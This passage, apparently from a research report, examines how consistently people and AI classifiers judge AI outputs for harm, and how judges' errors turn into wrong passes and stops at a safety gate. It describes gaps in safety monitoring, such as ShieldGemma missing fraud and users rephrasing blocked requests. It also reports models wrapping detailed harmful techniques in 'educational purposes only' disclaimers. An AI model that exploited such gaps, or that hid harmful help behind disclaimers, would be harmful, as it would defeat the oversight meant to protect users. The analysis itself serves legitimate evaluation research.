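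The difficulty fact-checkers have in the middle of the scale is likely to affect judges of AI safety too. When annotators in Ford and colleagues' study disagreed about how harmful Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers were, they were mostly one step apart, as fact-checkers are. A one-step difference changes the outcome if it crosses the pass mark. Lim suggests that politicians are sometimes deliberately ambiguous, which makes their statements harder to check. Someone seeking dangerous instructions from a language model has a similar reason to phrase the request so that it could be innocent.

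Fact-checkers' high agreement on blatant cases is less applicable to AI safety, partly because fact-checkers get constant practice with the kind of case they are supposed to catch. Most claims they publish verdicts on are at least partly false. Raters who screen AI outputs mostly see harmless ones, so their overall agreement can be high even if they often disagree about the few dangerous ones.

Fact-checkers also work mainly with past events, for which they can look up a vote, a budget or a transcript. The evaluator of a new model often has to judge what it might do later, with users and tools that weren't in the test. This is closer to rating a prediction, which Uscinski and Butler consider illegitimate even for politics, and to the national debt question, on which professional fact-checkers disagreed.

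Finally, anyone who doubts a political fact-check can repeat it, because the statement and most of the evidence are public. Markowitz and colleagues did so with online searches. Repeating METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol would require OpenAI's permission, because it relied on a special version of the model and on confidential answers from the company. A fact-checker can also publish "unproven" and return to the claim when more evidence appears. For a release decision, somebody has to choose whether "unproven" counts as a pass or a stop before the evaluators report.

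## How far people agree when they rate AI outputs for safety

Agreement between people who judge AI outputs for harm ranges from worse than chance to almost unanimous. It was lowest among psychiatrists who scored chatbot answers on eight five-point scales, and highest among AI safety researchers who answered one yes-or-no question about each of 32,592 video clips. A clear question seems to raise agreement more than professional expertise does, but the studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

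### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, wrote 90 messages that a person with a mental health problem might send to a chatbot. They varied how severe the problem was and how openly the message described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90. Three certified psychiatrists then scored the 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model wrote each one. Two factors concerned safety (how severe any harm might be, and how likely) and six concerned quality. One of the six, "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", covered how clearly an answer set out the limits of an AI. Before starting, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the scales together and discussing practice ratings where they differed.

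| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
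| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

By a common guideline, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and every single-rater figure falls below that level. On severity of harm, less than a fifth of the variation in scores came from real differences between the answers. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores improved reliability, but no factor reached 0.60, the guideline's threshold for good reliability.

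A negative alpha means that scores for the same answer differ more than scores picked at random from the whole set. This can happen when one judge is consistently stricter than another. If one judge gave every answer a 2 and another gave every answer a 4, they would always disagree, but two scores picked at random would match about half the time.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about some of the most dangerous subjects. Jafari and colleagues measured this with the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the scores from their mean. It was 0.598 points for answers to people with suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm, and 0.461 for ADHD, the subject with the least disagreement. According to the abstract, suicide and self-harm produced more disagreement than any other category, but in the paper's own figures the deviation was marginally higher for answers about hallucinations, at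 0.602. The gap between suicide and ADHD is modest, about 0.14 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.26. Disagreement did not rise steadily with the severity of the problem, since mild cases produced slightly more of it than moderate ones.

### Principle or carelessness?

Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists disagreed because they held different clinical principles. Their first piece of evidence is that psychiatrist A gave a higher score than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and a lower score in only 15%. If the differences came from careless mistakes, each psychiatrist would have given the higher score about equally often.

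The psychiatrists differed most clearly on the boundaries factor, where C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers. C explained in a later interview that an answer earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, which few did. A also applied a definite rule, but a different one, and was satisfied if an answer did not pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help.

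The interviews also showed broader differences. A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone and generally passed it if it could not. B worried that a safe but cold answer might make a person close the chat and never seek help. C stressed that an answer suited to one cultural community could be wrong for another.

This is good evidence that the psychiatrists differed in strictness, and very good evidence that two of them understood "boundaries" differently. The evidence for the other factors is weaker. The psychiatrists explained their principles after they had finished rating, so they may have made their scores sound more principled than they were. Each psychiatrist also rated each answer only once, so there is no way to measure how much their scores would have changed on a second reading.

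The paper is also inconsistent about the two harm scales. It first defines 5 as the best score on every factor, then treats a high score for harm as a sign of greater harm. C's averages on these scales were the highest of the three, at 4.73 and 4.78. The first definition seems more likely to fit these scores, because four widely used models are unlikely to have given dangerous advice almost every time. In that case, C was the most lenient judge of harm, despite being the strictest on boundaries and empathy. If 5 instead means the most harm, C was strict throughout and considered nearly every answer very dangerous. Scores so close to the maximum would also help explain the low ICCs for harm, as they may have for the neurosurgeons in Kara and Işık's study.

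Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have helped. They think one psychiatrist would have had to abandon a defensible position, and any agreement might have reflected group conformity. This seems too pessimistic for the boundaries factor. Whoever runs the gate can decide whether an answer must state that it comes from an AI, and all three psychiatrists could probably apply that rule consistently. The decision would remove most of the disagreement, though it would not show which rule is better for patients.

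Suicide risk is harder to reduce to a rule. B pointed out that each psychiatrist had to imagine who was receiving the answer, and they might have imagined different people. B added that there is no objective test for a good response. Psychiatrists also disagree about patients they can meet and question. Jafari and colleagues note that kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis, in the field trials of the current American diagnostic manual.

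Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, cannot represent their profession. Jafari and colleagues present the result only as proof that such disagreement can occur. But anyone who plans to use a few clinicians to screen AI answers about mental health should first measure how much they agree.

### Seventeen annotators and 2,904 answers

Agreement was much higher in Van Doren and Ford (2025), *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*. Twenty-six experienced red teamers wrote 726 prompts that sought help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half used only text and half combined text with an image. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus each answered every prompt. Seventeen trained annotators, who did not know which model they were rating, gave the 2,904 answers a total of 47,408 ratings on a scale from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely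 harmful").

Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.80 overall. It was 0.82 for GPT-4o, 0.79 for Qwen VL Plus, 0.69 for Pixtral 12B and 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Van Doren and Ford attribute Claude's low figure to its frequent refusals. More than half of the disagreements about Claude's answers were over whether an answer was a flat refusal or a harmless reply.

The follow-up by Ford and colleagues, which covers the same ratings and adds four newer models, casts doubt on this explanation. In its counts, annotators marked 63% of GPT-4o's ratings as refusals and only 13% of Claude Sonnet 3.5's, yet GPT-4o had the highest agreement. These counts contradict the paper's text, which also describes the Claude models as the most prone to refuse.

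Annotators gave Claude Sonnet 3.5's answers the lowest harm score 89% of the time, so two scores picked at random would match about 80% of the time. Yet Ford and colleagues report exact agreement of only 64%. They most likely counted "refusal" and "harmless reply" as different ratings, although both belong to the lowest category of harm. If so, much of the disagreement about Claude was over whether an answer was a refusal, not how harmful it was, and a gate would have passed both kinds of answer. The same method would have raised the agreement figure for GPT-4o, because most of its answers were refusals, which annotators could presumably recognise easily.

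The two papers also publish different alphas for the same models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 fell from 0.53 to 0.28 and GPT-4o rose from 0.82 to 0.94, presumably because the method of calculation changed. Gwet's AC2 puts the models in a very different order:

| Model | Rated "not at all harmful" | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Pixtral 12B | 38% | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 |
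| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 89% | 64% | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 |

Of the eight models, annotators agreed most about Claude Sonnet 3.5 and least about Pixtral 12B when agreement was measured by AC2, but their alpha was more than twice as high for Pixtral as for Claude Sonnet 3.5. As with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, much of the contrast is probably due to how much the answers varied in actual harm. Pixtral's ranged from harmless to extremely harmful, while nearly all of Claude Sonnet 3.5's were harmless.

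Fewer than 6% of the ratings for Claude Sonnet 3.5 were 3 or higher. If a gate blocked every answer rated 3 or higher, two annotators could therefore disagree on at most about 11% of the model's answers. Those disagreements could still include most of the answers that anyone wanted to block.

The annotators also differed in strictness. In Van Doren and Ford's statistical model, an annotator one standard deviation stricter than average had about twice the odds of calling a given answer harmful. Differences between prompts had roughly three times as large an effect, which helps explain why overall agreement was still good.

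### Judges who work from a written rule

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that operate a smartphone in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* They collected 700 moments when the agent's next action could cause harm, such as a screen asking for payment before a download. To check how far people agree, they had two product specialists from the internet industry review actions by eight agents. The specialists saw the user's instruction, the earlier steps, a screenshot, the action and written rules on what the agent could do without asking. They labelled each action safe, unsafe, or a failure to do anything useful.

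On 158 representative actions, the two agreed 86.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. On another 40 that the researchers classed as borderline, the figures were 85.0% and 0.75. Borderline cases ought to be harder, as they were for the fact-checkers, but these results neither confirm that nor rule it out. The confidence intervals for kappa, 0.69 to 0.87 for the representative actions and 0.57 to 0.91 for the borderline ones, are so wide that they could hide a large difference.

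The protocol probably settled many questions that judges would otherwise have answered from their own values. In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues rescored 200 stored actions by Gemini 3.1 Pro under a different protocol, and the share rated unsafe rose from 7.5% to 34%. Two careful judges using different protocols could therefore disagree on more than a quarter of these actions without either making a mistake.

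*Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement. It tested whether AI systems that generate video with sound would produce violent, sexual, hateful, illegal or politically sensitive material. Three judges, each with at least four years in AI safety research, watched all 32,592 clips. For each clip, they received a description of the harmful scene the prompt was meant to produce and decided whether the clip contained it. They were trained to distinguish harmful content from the mere presence of a related object or topic. They were unanimous on 96.3% of the clips, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.93.

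These judges had a narrower task than the psychiatrists. They only had to decide whether a clip showed the intended scene, without rating how harmful it was or imagining who might watch it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a "safe" verdict meant only that the scene was absent, so the clip could still have been harmful in some other way. This is a reasonable way to count successful attacks, but a release gate would also need to catch harms that nobody had described in advance.

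### What moves agreement

Judges should find it easier to agree when harm is obvious, and the near-unanimous verdicts on video clips fit this. Obvious harm helps most when judges only need to decide whether an output is harmful. Annotators could see that many of Pixtral 12B's answers were harmful but often differed about how harmful, so exact agreement was lowest for this model even though it was one of the most harmful.

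That is partly because the groups used different scales. The video judges had two options, the phone judges three, and the other groups five. With more options, people are more likely to differ by a single step, and across all eight models in Ford and colleagues' study, annotators were most likely to confuse "not at all harmful" with "mildly harmful". As with the fact-checkers, a scale with fewer options would hide many of these disagreements, but it wouldn't remove those where the ratings fall on opposite sides of the pass mark.

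Training seems to help when it gives everyone the same test to apply. Two psychiatrists still applied opposite rules about disclaimers after ninety minutes of discussion, whereas the video judges' training covered the exact distinction they would have to make. Part of the difference in agreement may be that violence on a screen is easier to identify than a missed chance to encourage someone to seek treatment.

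Expertise alone does not guarantee agreement. The product specialists agreed far more about phone actions than the psychiatrists did about therapy, but neither group rated the other's material, so we can learn little from the comparison about experts and lay people in general. Jafari and colleagues cite earlier work by Gordon and colleagues in which experts often failed to settle disagreements among lay raters and added professional disagreements of their own. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) cite a report that found that biosecurity experts disagreed widely about how much advances in AI add to the danger. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues also object that rating outputs for harm does not measure how much more harm a person could do with the model's help.

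Experts know more of the relevant considerations, so they also have more to disagree about. They are probably most useful for questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a chemical procedure would work, but their training may lead them to different views on how much risk to accept.

Agreement also depends on the judges' backgrounds. Jafari and colleagues report that DICES, a 2023 dataset on diversity in safety ratings of conversational AI, found substantial disagreement along demographic lines. Much of the high agreement reported elsewhere comes from less varied groups. Ford and colleagues used only native speakers of US English as annotators, and they warn that their results may not apply to other cultures. Some of the agreement among similar people may therefore come from shared errors.

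For *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues recruited 637 raters from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each rater judged about 50 AI-generated images from a set of 1,000, scoring on five-point scales how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. They also marked whether the image was biased, sexually explicit or violent, and could add a comment. Raters consistently expected more harm to others than to themselves, and the size of this gap varied between demographic groups. If raters are asked only "how harmful is this?", some may report harm to themselves and others may report harm to other people, so their ratings could differ even when they see an image in the same way.

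In the 5,372 comments, raters described much that the three categories left out. Fear was the emotion they mentioned most often, and some of them mentioned it about images they had not marked as harmful. Distorted faces frightened people, and red paint disturbed them because it looked like blood. Others objected that an image was badly made or did not match the prompt. Two raters who both gave a 3 could therefore have meant quite different things, and no agreement statistic would show the difference.

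The comments are not a representative sample of what raters thought. A third of the raters left none, while 90 people wrote more than 20 each, which made up at least a third of the total. The comments still show that the categories were incomplete. Wang and colleagues recommend asking separately about harm to oneself and harm to others, and giving raters more room to explain their reasoning.

### Would AI judges be steadier?

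AI judges disagree with each other much as people do. But a single AI classifier does not get tired, and with fixed settings it should give the same verdict on the same answer every time, so some developers might prefer AI judges to people.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) compared three widely used safety classifiers: Meta's LlamaGuard, Google's ShieldGemma and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. Five openly available language models answered 346 harmful questions under four conditions, three of which supplied documents for the model to consult. Each classifier labelled the answers safe or unsafe. LlamaGuard and WildGuard agreed with a kappa of 0.66, while the two pairs with ShieldGemma had kappas of 0.47 and 0.48. All three values are lower than those for the two people who judged phone actions, though the material was different.

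Overall, the classifiers flagged fairly similar shares of the answers. The shares for particular subjects show where they differ:

| Subject | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
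| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

The fraud questions produced 400 answers. ShieldGemma flagged about one of them, LlamaGuard 59 and WildGuard 65. At least two of the three classifiers flagged 52 answers, and if those are counted as harmful, ShieldGemma missed at least 51 of them. It probably missed them because of how it defines harm. ShieldGemma checks text against four policies, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and none of them mentions fraud.

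If ShieldGemma rated the same 400 answers again, it would presumably flag the same one and miss the same 51, so its two sets of ratings would match perfectly. A tired human judge might also miss many of those 51 but would probably catch some on a second reading.

The majority verdict can also be wrong. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser read some of the answers themselves, they found ones that the classifiers had passed but probably should have flagged, typically about historical events or nonviolent crimes. In other cases, a model's answer included a disclaimer that the information was for educational purposes only, followed by a detailed explanation of the harmful technique.

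Jiang and colleagues tried three larger, general-purpose AI models as judges of their video clips. The models were unanimous on only 62.3% of the clips, compared with 96.3% for the human judges. The models missed harm that sound and picture conveyed together, as well as harmful text and symbols within the frames, so the researchers based their results on the human verdicts. All three models were lighter versions of their makers' systems, and the strongest models might have done better.

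AI judges also do well when the question is narrow. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether an answer gave the same information as a reference text. It agreed with human annotators on 95% to 96% of 100 answers, with a kappa of at least 0.90. When an AI judge had to sort refusals by reason, such as safety concerns or missing information, agreement fell to 85% and kappa to 0.71–0.73.

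A consistent judge's errors are easier to find. Testing ShieldGemma on a few dozen answers known to assist fraud would probably have exposed the gap, and a developer could then have sent such cases to another judge. But someone would have had to think of testing for fraud and to establish, without relying on ShieldGemma, which answers were harmful.

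## How judges' errors become wrong passes and wrong stops

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of dangerous cases they flag, and their *specificity* is the share of harmless cases they clear. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 misses 15 of every 100 dangerous cases, which become wrong passes. A judge with a specificity of 0.90 flags 10 of every 100 harmless cases, which become wrong stops.

Agreement between judges is not enough to calculate either error rate. Two judges who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 82% of cases, and so do two judges who are each wrong 90% of the time. Real judges are rarely that bad, but researchers can't distinguish the two pairs in an agreement study unless it includes some cases whose answers are known.

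### When danger is rare

Suppose a language model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are dangerous, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90. The judge flags 17 of the 20 dangerous outputs and 98 of the 980 harmless ones, so 17 of the 115 flags (15%) are correct. The other 885 outputs pass, and 3 of them are dangerous.

The gate is still useful, because it lowers the share of dangerous outputs from 2% to about 0.3%. But the judge classifies only 89.9% of outputs correctly, whereas someone who passed everything without reading it would classify 98% correctly. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a judge when dangerous outputs are rare.

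The share of flags that are right is the judge's *precision*:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

For the same judge, precision falls steeply with the base rate:

| Share of cases that are dangerous | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 89% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 2% | 15% |
| 0.05% | 0.4% |

The last row is realistic for some dangers. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. At that rate, the judge would raise about 235 wrong flags for every right one. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text filter, used test sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts. This makes precision look much better than it would be in use, so the paper reports precision at assumed harm rates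 of 1%, 5% and 10%.

As danger becomes rarer, a gate must make far fewer false stops for the same share of its stops to be right. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly stops 1% of innocent interactions. If 1 interaction in 100 is an attack, 47.6% of its stops are right. If only 1 in 1,000 is an attack, it must wrongly stop no more than 0.1% of innocent interactions to keep that share about the same. Checking only high-value moments, such as large money transfers, can also help, because attacks are more common there.

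*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from Ash, a mental health chatbot whose company employs four of the paper's six authors. Clinicians working blind read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6 of them. An AI judge had flagged all 6, along with 5 of the other 594. Its specificity was therefore 99.2%, even though 5 of its 11 flags were wrong. Its measured sensitivity was 100%, but with only six cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. The sample gave a good estimate of how often the judge raised false alarms but a very rough one of how often it missed something.

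These calculations also treat sensitivity as fixed, which is optimistic for human judges. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. They also raised fewer false alarms, apparently because they became less willing to report a target. A rater who sees almost nothing but harmless answers may likewise become less willing to flag a harmful one.

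### Cases near the pass mark

Sensitivity is an average over blatant and borderline cases, and a judge may do much worse on the borderline ones. Suppose a gate blocks every output that scores 3 or higher on a five-point severity scale, and judges' scores are normally distributed around the true severity with a standard deviation of 0.8. An output with a true severity of 3.2 passes if the judge's error lowers its score by more than 0.2 points, which happens 40% of the time. An output with a true severity of 4.5 passes only if the error lowers its score by more than 1.5 points, which happens 3% of the time.

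The same judge would therefore have a sensitivity of 97% on a test using only the severe outputs and 60% on a test using only the borderline ones. A developer who tests judges only on severe outputs will overestimate how many dangerous outputs the judges catch.

These figures depend heavily on how strict the judge is. A judge who scores half a point milder passes the borderline output 65% of the time, and one who scores half a point stricter passes it 19% of the time. If a model's outputs score 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, then 84% fall below the limit and pass. A judge half a point stricter would pass only 69% of the same outputs. Anyone comparing two versions of a model would therefore need to use the same judges for both or have the new judges rescore some of the old outputs.

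Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute variation among fingerprint examiners to unstated personal thresholds. Strictness mattered less among reviewers for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) reanalysed about 6,000 reviewer scores from 2014, given on a ten-point scale. They modelled each score as the sum of the paper's quality as all reviewers saw it, the reviewer's strictness, and that reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. The variances of these components were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so strictness accounted for about 9% of the variation. Correcting for it did not remove the much larger differences of opinion.

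### Choosing the pass mark from costs

Moving the pass mark trades one kind of error for the other without making the judge any better. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, showed how unequal this trade can be by fitting a statistical model to the results of a large test of fingerprint examiners. In the model, lowering the examiners' threshold for declaring a match by about one standard deviation raises false matches roughly fifteenfold, from about 0.15% to 2.2%, while correct matches increase by less than half. A declared match is about 500 times as likely for prints from the same finger as for prints from different fingers at the original threshold, but about 39 times as likely at the lower one.

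The best pass mark depends on the relative costs of the two errors. If *p* is the probability that a case is dangerous, given everything the judge has seen, then blocking it has the lower expected cost when:

*p* × cost of a false pass > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false stop

If a false pass is 10 times as bad as a false stop, the gate should block anything with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being dangerous. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 101. Courts instead treat a wrongful stop as the worse error. Thompson's model follows the traditional view that convicting an innocent person is about ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so a conviction requires strong evidence.

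The rule also gives the score above which to stop an output. Suppose 2% of outputs are dangerous, harmless outputs score 2 on average and dangerous ones score 4, both with a standard deviation of 0.8. If one false pass does as much harm as *R* false stops, the limit that minimizes expected harm is 3 + 0.32 × ln(49 ÷ *R*). The 49 is the number of harmless outputs for each dangerous one, and 0.32 is 0.8² divided by the difference between the averages.

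| One false pass costs as much as | Cheapest limit | Dangerous outputs passed, per 1,000 | Harmless outputs blocked, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false stops | 3.5 | 5.4 | 29 |
| 100 false stops | 2.8 | 1.2 | 164 |
| 1,000 false stops | 2.0 | 0.1 | 473 |

With the highest cost ratio, the gate blocks almost half of all harmless outputs. No other limit would have a lower total cost, so a developer who finds that unacceptable needs better judgments. If the spread in scores came entirely from judges' random errors and the developer could halve it, perhaps by averaging several judges' scores, the limit with the lowest total cost would block only about 28 harmless outputs and pass even fewer dangerous ones.

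The harm from a wrong flag also depends on what happens next. Stamatis and colleagues deliberately set their AI judge to flag too much, because a flag only sent the conversation to a clinician. If a flag cut off the user mid-conversation, wrong flags would do more harm and would justify a higher threshold for flagging.

This kind of calculation suits a filter on millions of outputs because the filter makes the same decision repeatedly. The developer can count its errors, estimate the harm they cause and adjust the limit the following week. The filter's sensitivity can still overstate the protection it provides, because people can rephrase a blocked request. If it misses 15% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has about an 80% chance of getting through at least once.

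A release happens once, so a low average error rate does not reduce the harm if this particular verdict is wrong. A false pass exposes everyone to whatever the evaluators missed. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can recall the copies. A false stop deprives people of a useful model, but the developer can still release it later.

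One false pass could therefore easily do as much harm as thousands of false stops, and the rule would then block a release that had even a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such harm. No evaluator can reliably tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100, because too few comparable releases have known outcomes. When a false pass is this much worse than a false stop, finding no convincing sign of danger is not enough reason to pass the model.

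### Testing judges on known cases

The most direct way to measure a judge's errors is to include cases with known answers. Forensic science has done this on a large scale. After examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombing, a review committee at the FBI Laboratory recommended testing how well examiners perform. One false match was not enough to estimate how common such errors were.

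*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011) reports the first large test of fingerprint examiners' accuracy. Each of 169 examiners compared about 100 pairs of prints, drawn from 520 pairs from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. They wrongly declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers (0.1%) and wrongly ruled one out in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger. Of the examiners, 85% wrongly ruled out at least one match, although 65% said they were unaware of having made any such error since their training. Experienced judges' confidence in their own record is therefore weak evidence about their error rate.

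Average error rates can also hide large differences between judges. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), 156 examiners gave 14,224 responses. Only 0.2% of responses on non-matching pairs were false matches, and one examiner made most of them. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* found a similar pattern in 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. About 80% of the 173 examiners made no false matches or false exclusions, and a few examiners made most of the errors. A suspect whose evidence goes to one of those few examiners faces a much higher risk of an error than the average suggests.

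Sensitivity also depends on whether undecided cases are counted. In the 2025 fingerprint test, examiners correctly identified 62.6% of matching pairs and wrongly excluded 4.2%. They called the rest inconclusive or unsuitable for comparison. Their sensitivity was therefore 63% across all matching pairs, or 94% across those on which they reached a conclusion. The lower figure is the relevant one for a safety gate that passes every case its judges cannot decide.

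People may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center therefore plants mock cases in the ordinary work of its firearms section. Staff outside the section fire the bullets and package them like police evidence. In 51 such cases over five and a half years, examiners made no false matches or false eliminations, but they reported "inconclusive" for 31% of true matches and 74% of true non-matches. The laboratory accepted that answer as satisfactory when the evidence was poor. Some of the cases were difficult by design, but judges who often answer "inconclusive" also have fewer chances to make a recorded error.

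Airports continuously plant test cases by projecting images of bombs, guns and knives into X-rays of real luggage. Under EU rules, screeners who miss too many must retrain. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one airport caught 88% of these images. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of 600, they judged that about a third had visible flaws or showed implausible scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The 88% may therefore overstate the share of real weapons they would catch. The planted images also make threats appear more often, which should help screeners stay alert.

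Journals have tested their reviewers in the same way. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study that approached 607 reviewers and gave them reports of medical trials with nine major errors deliberately added. The reviewers found 2.6 of the errors on average. According to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, nearly a quarter found one or none. This is far worse than the fingerprint examiners' results, probably because a reviewer has to search a long document for problems, while an examiner has two prints to compare.

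People who supervise AI judges can also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. A developer that relies on human review to catch an AI judge's mistakes should measure both rates for its own reviewers before assuming that the review works.

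The number of planted cases matters as much as their realism. A judge who catches 17 of 20 has a measured sensitivity of 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 97%. If the judge catches 170 of 200, the interval narrows to about 79% to 90%.

Once a developer knows a judge's error rates, it can estimate how many cases are really dangerous, even though it still does not know which ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

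true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example with 1,000 outputs, the judge flagged 11.5%, so the estimate is (0.115 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ 0.75 = 2%, which is correct. But if the developer had estimated specificity as 0.89 instead of 0.90, the result would be 0.7%, and at 0.91 it would be 3.3%. When dangerous outputs are rare, a small error in specificity therefore changes the result a lot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

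The checks need not take much work. For *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), one volunteer examined the labels on 450 images, including 30 with known answers and 20 repeats. Of the known images they reached a decision on, the volunteer accepted 29% of the wrong labels and rejected none of the correct ones. The researchers could then correct the main results for these misses, though only roughly, because there were just 30 known images.

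### Repeating the judgment

Having a judge rate the same cases twice can reveal a minimum error rate, even when the right answers are unknown. If every case has one right answer, a judge who changes 10% of verdicts on the second reading was wrong at least once in each of those cases, so at least 5% of the verdicts across both readings are wrong. The true figure could be much higher, since a judge can make the same mistake twice.

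In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their matches and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changes were to "inconclusive". The examiners also repeated 30% of their wrong exclusions, so a second reading by the same person would have left many of those errors in place.

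NeurIPS has tested its whole review process by having two separate committees judge the same papers. In 2014, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger experiment in 2021, in which two committees, unaware of the experiment, disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on 35%, so kappa was about 0.34. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time.

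Some of those papers could reasonably have been accepted or rejected. When Beygelzimer and colleagues excluded disagreements over papers a committee had marked borderline, the share fell to 16%.

A higher bar made selection more arbitrary. The committees chose 29 and 25 papers for the most prestigious presentations, but only 3 appeared on both lists. About 89% of the papers on one committee's list were missing from the other's, even though the committees disagreed about these selections for just 5.8% of papers, a much lower rate than 23%.

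The ethics flags look even more like an AI safety gate. One committee flagged 23 papers for possible ethical problems and the other flagged 22, with only 3 in common. The committees agreed on 95.6% of papers, but kappa was only about 0.11. Beygelzimer and colleagues point to reviewers' uncertainty about what they should flag.

The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many papers had problems, including those both committees missed, by a method ecologists use to count animals. Each committee flagged only about 13% of the papers the other had flagged. If every flag was right and the committees searched independently, the total number of papers with problems would be about 23 × 22 ÷ 3, or 169. Some flags were presumably unnecessary, which makes this estimate too high. It would be too low if both committees tended to notice the same obvious problems.

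Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, applied a related method to the written reviews from 2021. They estimated that one reviewer raises about 6% of the distinct issues that a large group of similar reviewers would raise. They also used a language model to check concrete criticisms against the final papers, and found that the papers clearly refuted 18% of the criticisms. Some of those criticisms may have been right when written, because authors could have fixed the problem after the review.

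### Waiting for the outcome

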